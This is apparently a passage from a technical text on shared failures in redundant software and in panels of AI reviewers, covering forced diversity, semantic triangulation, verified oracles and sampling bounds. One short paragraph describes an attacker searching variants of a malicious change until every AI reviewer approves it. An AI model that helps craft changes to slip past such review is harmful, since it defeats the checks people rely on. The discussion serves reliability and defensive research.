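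When models pool their findings, only one has to notice a bug. Confirming a report is harder because the panel has to correctly judge a claim that already sounds plausible. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for flaws in security libraries and compilers, in which some AI agents argued for each suspected flaw and others had instructions to refute it. Ten reviewing agents unanimously agreed that OpenSSL had a flaw that would let attackers decrypt messages by watching how the program reacted to altered ones. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist.

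Agents also made the opposite mistake, unanimously rejecting a suspected bug in lcms2, a colour-management library. The finding was later revived and recognised as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-41254. In both cases, a vote would have given the wrong answer without any dissent.

Agarwal also gave the surviving reports to a critic from a different model family. The critic refuted about five reports that the earlier reviewers had let through, roughly 3% of all rejections, and found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that those reviewers had approved. These gains are useful but modest, and Agarwal did not test whether one more reviewer from the original family would have caught the same mistakes.

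When a panel of models reviews code from strangers, an attacker with access to the same models can run them on many variants of a malicious change and submit one that they all approve. The 90.9% success rate of unanimous verdicts does not apply to a change selected in this way.

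## Ways to find or reduce the failures that versions share

Another version or judge often adds little, because it tends to fail where the others do. It can help more to change how people write the versions, what they ask a model to write, or how they decide whether an output is right.

### Forcing the versions to differ

*Forced diversity* requires the versions to use different methods, languages or algorithms, instead of only keeping the teams apart. The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula shows that this can reduce joint failures, but not which differences to require. In the missile-launch program, many coding agents wrongly used the circumcircle for the circle test. With hindsight, a good requirement would have been for half the programmers to draw a disc of the permitted radius around each of the three points and check whether all three discs share a point. A circle of that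 radius centred on a shared point contains all three original points. This method doesn't need the circumcircle, so the mistake would be unlikely to appear in both halves.

But someone has to suspect that programmers will make mistakes in the circle test before prescribing a second method for it. Requiring another programming language takes no such insight, but it did little to reduce the failures shared by the programs that Ron and colleagues tested.

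There is still a reason to force diversity without knowing which differences matter. If one of two versions has no faults, comparing them can expose every failure of the other, so the comparison has a blind spot only if both are faulty. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, calculated how forced diversity affects this risk. Suppose that method A produces a faulty program with probability *a* = 0.05 and method B with probability *b* = 0.5, but nobody knows which method is better. If the project uses each method once, both programs are faulty with probability

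*ab* = 0.025.

If each team chooses for itself, and picks A with probability α, both are faulty with probability

(α*a* + (1 − α)*b*)²,

which is 0.076 when α is one half. Forcing diversity is safer unless α exceeds 1/(1 + √(*a*/*b*)), which is 76% in this example.

Two faulty programs may also have no failures in common. Popov and colleagues paired programs from different universities in Knight and Leveson's data. Both programs failed at least once in 90 of these pairs, and in 54 of those 90, they never failed on the same test. However, a million random tests can't rule out rarer shared failures.

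The calculation with methods A and B shows a benefit even if both methods lead to the same mistakes. Popov and colleagues give an example with C and Pascal programs for a mathematical problem called Factovisors. Both programs were faulty in 2.1% of the pairs with one program in each language, and in 3.9% of the pairs drawn without regard to language. Only 3 of the 29 Pascal programs were faulty, compared with 45 of the 217 C programs. When both programs in a pair were faulty, they failed together on some input in 76% of the mixed-language pairs and 60% of the others. The benefit therefore came from the lower proportion of faulty Pascal programs rather than from more varied mistakes, although three faulty Pascal programs are too few to support a general conclusion.

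Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, tested several requirements meant to force diversity on a large population of programs. Some combinations reduced joint failures much more than leaving the choices to the programmers. But the gains varied considerably between requirements and between problems, and the results didn't support a simple rule such as "the more diversity the better". Researchers at City University's Centre for Software Reliability also showed that a requirement can lead to different faults without making the pair more reliable. That fits Brilliant and colleagues' finding that programs with different mistakes can fail on the same inputs.

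A project can also have its teams work from different sources. On Ethereum's Sepolia network, all the clients failed because they followed the same sentence in the specification about the deposit contract. A team that had worked from the contract's code might have noticed that the contract emitted a second kind of event. But such a team will sometimes depart from a correct specification, and someone then has to settle the disagreement.

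### Asking for the inverse

A language model that writes two programs for the same task may make the same mistake in both, so comparing them can miss it. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead ask the model to solve the task and a related one, then check whether the two programs are consistent with each other.

Suppose the task is to print a list of words on one line with commas between them. Some words contain commas themselves, so the program must put a slash before every comma or slash that belongs to a word. A programmer might remember to do this for commas but forget about slashes:

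| Words in the list | Correct line | Faulty line |
|---|---|---|
| one word, `a,b` | `a/,b` | `a/,b` |
| two words, `a/` and `b` | `a//,b` | `a/,b` |

If two printers share a mistake that makes them print the same line for two different lists, they still agree on every list, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. *Semantic triangulation* asks the model for a parser, which turns a line back into a list, and checks that printing a list and parsing the result returns the original. No parser can recover both lists from the same line, so the check fails for at least one of them, whatever parser the model writes.

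Dai and colleagues require the new task to be *dissociative*, or different enough that the model probably needs another algorithm and makes other mistakes. The check must also be *bijection-inducing*, meaning it matches each possible behaviour of the printer with exactly one behaviour of the parser. A wrong printer then passes only if the parser is wrong in the corresponding way. Finally, the check must be *correctness-coupling*, so that a correct printer matches a correct parser.

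Printing a list and parsing it back is not enough to meet the second requirement. A printer could wrongly put a slash before every letter, and a lenient parser could ignore those slashes. The original list would come back even though the printed line was wrong. Dai and colleagues therefore also check that the parser never returns the same list for two different lines. The lenient parser fails this check because it returns the same list for `a` and `/a`. When they removed this part of the check and similar parts of their other checks, the probability that a passing program was correct fell by 23% on average.

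The method can help even if the model finds both tasks equally hard. Suppose 30% of its programs for a task are right, 50% share one mistake and 20% share another. If two random programs agree, the probability that they are right is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 24%.

Now suppose the model also solves the inverse task 30% of the time, but the mistake that matches the common one occurs in only 20% of its inverses, and the mistake that matches the rarer one occurs in 50%. If a program and an inverse fit together, the probability that they are right is

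0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 31%.

Dai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how models make mistakes, some change of task always improves on plain agreement. They didn't prove that inversion is such a change, so they tested it.

Many tasks have no exact inverse. For example, 2 and −2 have the same square, so nobody can recover the original number from the square alone. For these tasks, the researchers' tool prompts the language model for a program that lists every input with a given output. If a task allows several right answers, it also prompts for one that lists them all. On one such problem, GPT-4o wrote a correct program in only 7% of its attempts and made one particular mistake in 23%. Triangulation selected a correct program, whereas choosing the most common behaviour would have selected a program with that mistake.

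The main test used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 programming-contest problems. Programs that passed triangulation were correct about 16 percentage points more often than programs that passed the best alternative check. The tool can also decline to choose a program, and when it did choose, it was right about 7 percentage points more often than a rule that accepts a program only if at least half of the model's attempts behave the same way. Translating the task into Chinese or altering it slightly hardly helped, which supports the idea that the second task must require a different algorithm. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, so the gain with current models may differ.

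Triangulation took about 2.5 times as long as choosing the most common behaviour and used 4.9 times as much generated and processed text. In about half of the tool's failures, the model couldn't solve the new task, so the tool failed to recognise a correct program. Another 17% occurred when wrong programs matched, often because the model had used a solution to the original task inside its inverse. Tasks with a yes-or-no answer are also hard to invert, because each answer may have far too many inputs to list.

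The method also relies on an unambiguous task description. If the description specifies only "the usual separator" and the model interprets this as a semicolon in both tasks, the printer and parser will be compatible but both wrong.

### Judging outputs without a vote

Other oracles don't use agreement between versions at all, but they can still share the versions' mistakes:

| Oracle | How it judges an output | When it misses a failure that all versions share |
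|---|---|---|
| Verified reference | compares it with a program proved to follow a formal specification | the formal specification contains the same error |
| Metamorphic relation | checks a rule that links two or more runs of one program | the faulty outputs also satisfy the rule |
| Security invariant | checks a condition that must hold in every run | the condition comes from the same mistaken text |
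| Sanitizer | stops the program at an invalid memory access or similar error | the program gives a wrong answer without such an error |
| Hand-derived test vector | compares it with an answer that a person worked out | the person misread the text in the same way, or chose other inputs |

In *Morpheus*, Yahyazadeh, Chau and colleagues (2021) built a verified reference implementation of PKCS#1 v1.5, the RSA signature format whose padding many programs had failed to check properly. They wrote the standard's rules as a logical formula and used the proof assistant Coq to prove that their implementation accepts a block of bytes exactly when the block satisfies the formula. Of the 45 libraries they compared with this implementation, 40 departed from the standard, and six of those allowed attackers to forge signatures.

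A reference alone wouldn't have found these forgeries, because someone also has to supply inputs that expose the failures. When a library accepted a block with a byte missing from one part and an extra byte in another, the researchers' tool tried moving more bytes in the same way, which showed how much room a forger would have. General-purpose tools that alter inputs at random found fewer problems.

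In one case, 33 of the 45 libraries rejected valid signatures that omitted an empty parameter. Successive versions of the standard had differed on whether to write out this parameter or omit it, and the latest version allows both. A majority vote would have marked as faulty the libraries that accepted these signatures, although about 4% of the certificates in a sample omitted the parameter.

The proof guarantees only that the reference follows the formula the researchers wrote by hand. That formula requires the key's length in bytes to be a power of two, but the standard has no such rule. A 3,072-bit key is 384 bytes long, so the reference rejects every signature made with one. The restriction may have been deliberate, since the researchers kept the key size fixed in their tests, but anyone who reused the reference with such keys would wrongly conclude that correct libraries were faulty.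 *Formal Verification of PKCS#1 Signature Parser using Frama-C* (2025) describes proving properties of a parser's C code directly, which requires no separate reference but still requires a correct formal specification.

Metamorphic relations usually take less work. Mouha's condition for finding the SHA-3 fault was a metamorphic relation between hashing a message whole and hashing it in pieces. A relation can also expose the circumcircle mistake. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 6) fit inside a circle of radius 8. If the third point moves to (5, 1), which lies inside the original triangle, the points must still fit. A program that uses the circumcircle accepts the first set and rejects the second, so it breaks the relation even if every other version makes the same mistake. Shifting all three points together wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the circumcircle would stay the same size.

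A security invariant for signatures might be that the library must reject a valid block if any single byte is changed. Testing this would expose an ignored byte even if all 45 libraries ignored it. But an invariant can miss failures if its source is wrong. For instance, a test that enforced only the faulty pointer rule in Dashevskyi's memo would accept a message that causes an endless loop.

Sanitizers check programs against the rules of the programming language, so a misread specification doesn't affect them. A sanitizer that checks memory accesses could have stopped the SHA-3 code at the overflow, but only if a test had triggered it.

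Hand-derived answers depend on someone's reading of the specification. In PODS, an incorrect acceptance test left the same fault in all three programs. Language models can also repeat their own mistakes when they write checks. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a task required choosing at least as many black balls as white ones, but a model's program always chose equal numbers. The model separately wrote a condition for checking the result, which contained the same mistake and so accepted the program's answer.

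In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) ask a model to judge whether a program's output is right, showing it only the specification, the input and the output. In tests with three models, hiding the code improved a standard measure of correlation between the verdicts and the truth by up to 39% compared with showing it. Tambon and Papadakis apparently used the same experiments to choose how many outputs the model had to approve, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. Hiding the code also doesn't help when the model misreads the specification.

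### Two methods or the better one twice

A project with a limited budget has to decide whether to extend its best method or add a different one. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, adapted Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function to this choice. For each fault *i*, let θ_A(*i*) be the probability that method A misses it, and θ_B(*i*) the probability that method B does. If the two searches are independent for any given fault, the average share of faults missed is

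E[θ_A²] after using A twice, and E[θ_A θ_B] after using each method once.

Using the same fault-finding method a second time brings a smaller gain than the first, because the faults that remain are mostly ones the method is bad at finding. If two methods would miss equally many faults when each is used twice, using each once misses no more faults than using either one twice.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with data from an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 looked for them by testing. The results for two people are calculated from how often individuals missed each fault:

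| Who looked for faults | Missed in program 1 | Missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

Code readers did better than testers individually, but a reader and a tester together missed a smaller share of the faults than two readers did. In program 2, 15% of the readers missed one of the faults, compared with 94% of the testers. For another fault, the figures were 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. These numbers weight every fault equally, so they don't show how much each combination would improve reliability.

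The argument is even stronger for differential testing, because θ is exactly 1 for a fault that makes every version give the same wrong outputs. Suppose comparison finds 90% of all faults, and the other 10% are of this kind. Repeating the comparison still leaves 10%. Adding a code review that finds half of the faults of each kind leaves 5%, although the review alone is much weaker than comparison. If the review catches only a fifth of the shared faults, 8% remain.

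### Estimating what is still missed

A project can test its other checks by planting known faults that make every version give the same wrong output. Suppose the checks find 15 of 20 planted faults and 6 real faults that all the versions share. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 6 / 0.75 = 8 real faults, and about two remain. With so few faults, this is only a rough estimate.

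The planted faults must also resemble real ones. The railway researchers planted faults they had found in fieldwork at signalling contractors. On average, code readers missed 70% of the faults in code for train subroutes and 33% of the others, so planting only one kind would have given a misleading estimate of how well code reading works.

A project can estimate the rate of unanimous failure by checking a random sample of the outputs on which all versions agree. Let *u* be the fraction of these agreed outputs that are wrong. The probability that *n* random ones include no errors is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound:

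*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a sample of *n* agreed outputs contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among agreed outputs is about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. Finding no errors in 300 outputs therefore bounds the rate at about 1%, and finding none in 3,000 bounds it at about 0.1%. If the sample contains one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. Popov and colleagues apply the same rule to the missile-launch programs that never failed in a million tests, whose failure rates could still be as high as three in a million.

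Such a sample is practical when unanimous failures are common. In Kohli's main test, 9% of the nine judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong, so checking 32 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Rare failures require far more checking. Versions 3 and 25 of the missile-launch program failed together on 94 tests in a million. Even if they gave the same wrong output each time, a tester would have to check about 32,000 agreed results for a 95% chance of finding an error, and each result contains 241 values.

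Testers can reduce this work if they know which inputs are hard. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs were hard, two versions failed together on 8.1 in 100,000 inputs overall but on 810 in 100,000 hard ones. If their wrong outputs always match, testers need about 37,000 checks on random inputs for a 95% chance of finding a shared failure, but about 370 if they sample only hard inputs. A bound from a sample of hard inputs applies only to hard inputs, so testers still need a separate sample of the rest.

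The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the sample recognises every wrong answer. If they recognise only a fraction *s*, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). Planted errors can help estimate *s*. If the checker notices three quarters of them, a clean sample of 3,000 gives a bound of about 0.13% instead of 0.1%. If the checker has misread the specification in the same way as the programmers, *s* is zero for the resulting errors, and increasing the sample size won't reveal them.

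A random sample also doesn't protect against inputs that an attacker chooses. Checking three million results on which all versions agree and finding no errors would bound the rate of unanimous failure at about one in a million, but random pieces of a message trigger the SHA-3 overflow about 60 times less often than that. Finding such an input takes a directed search, like the one Mouha made with KLEE.
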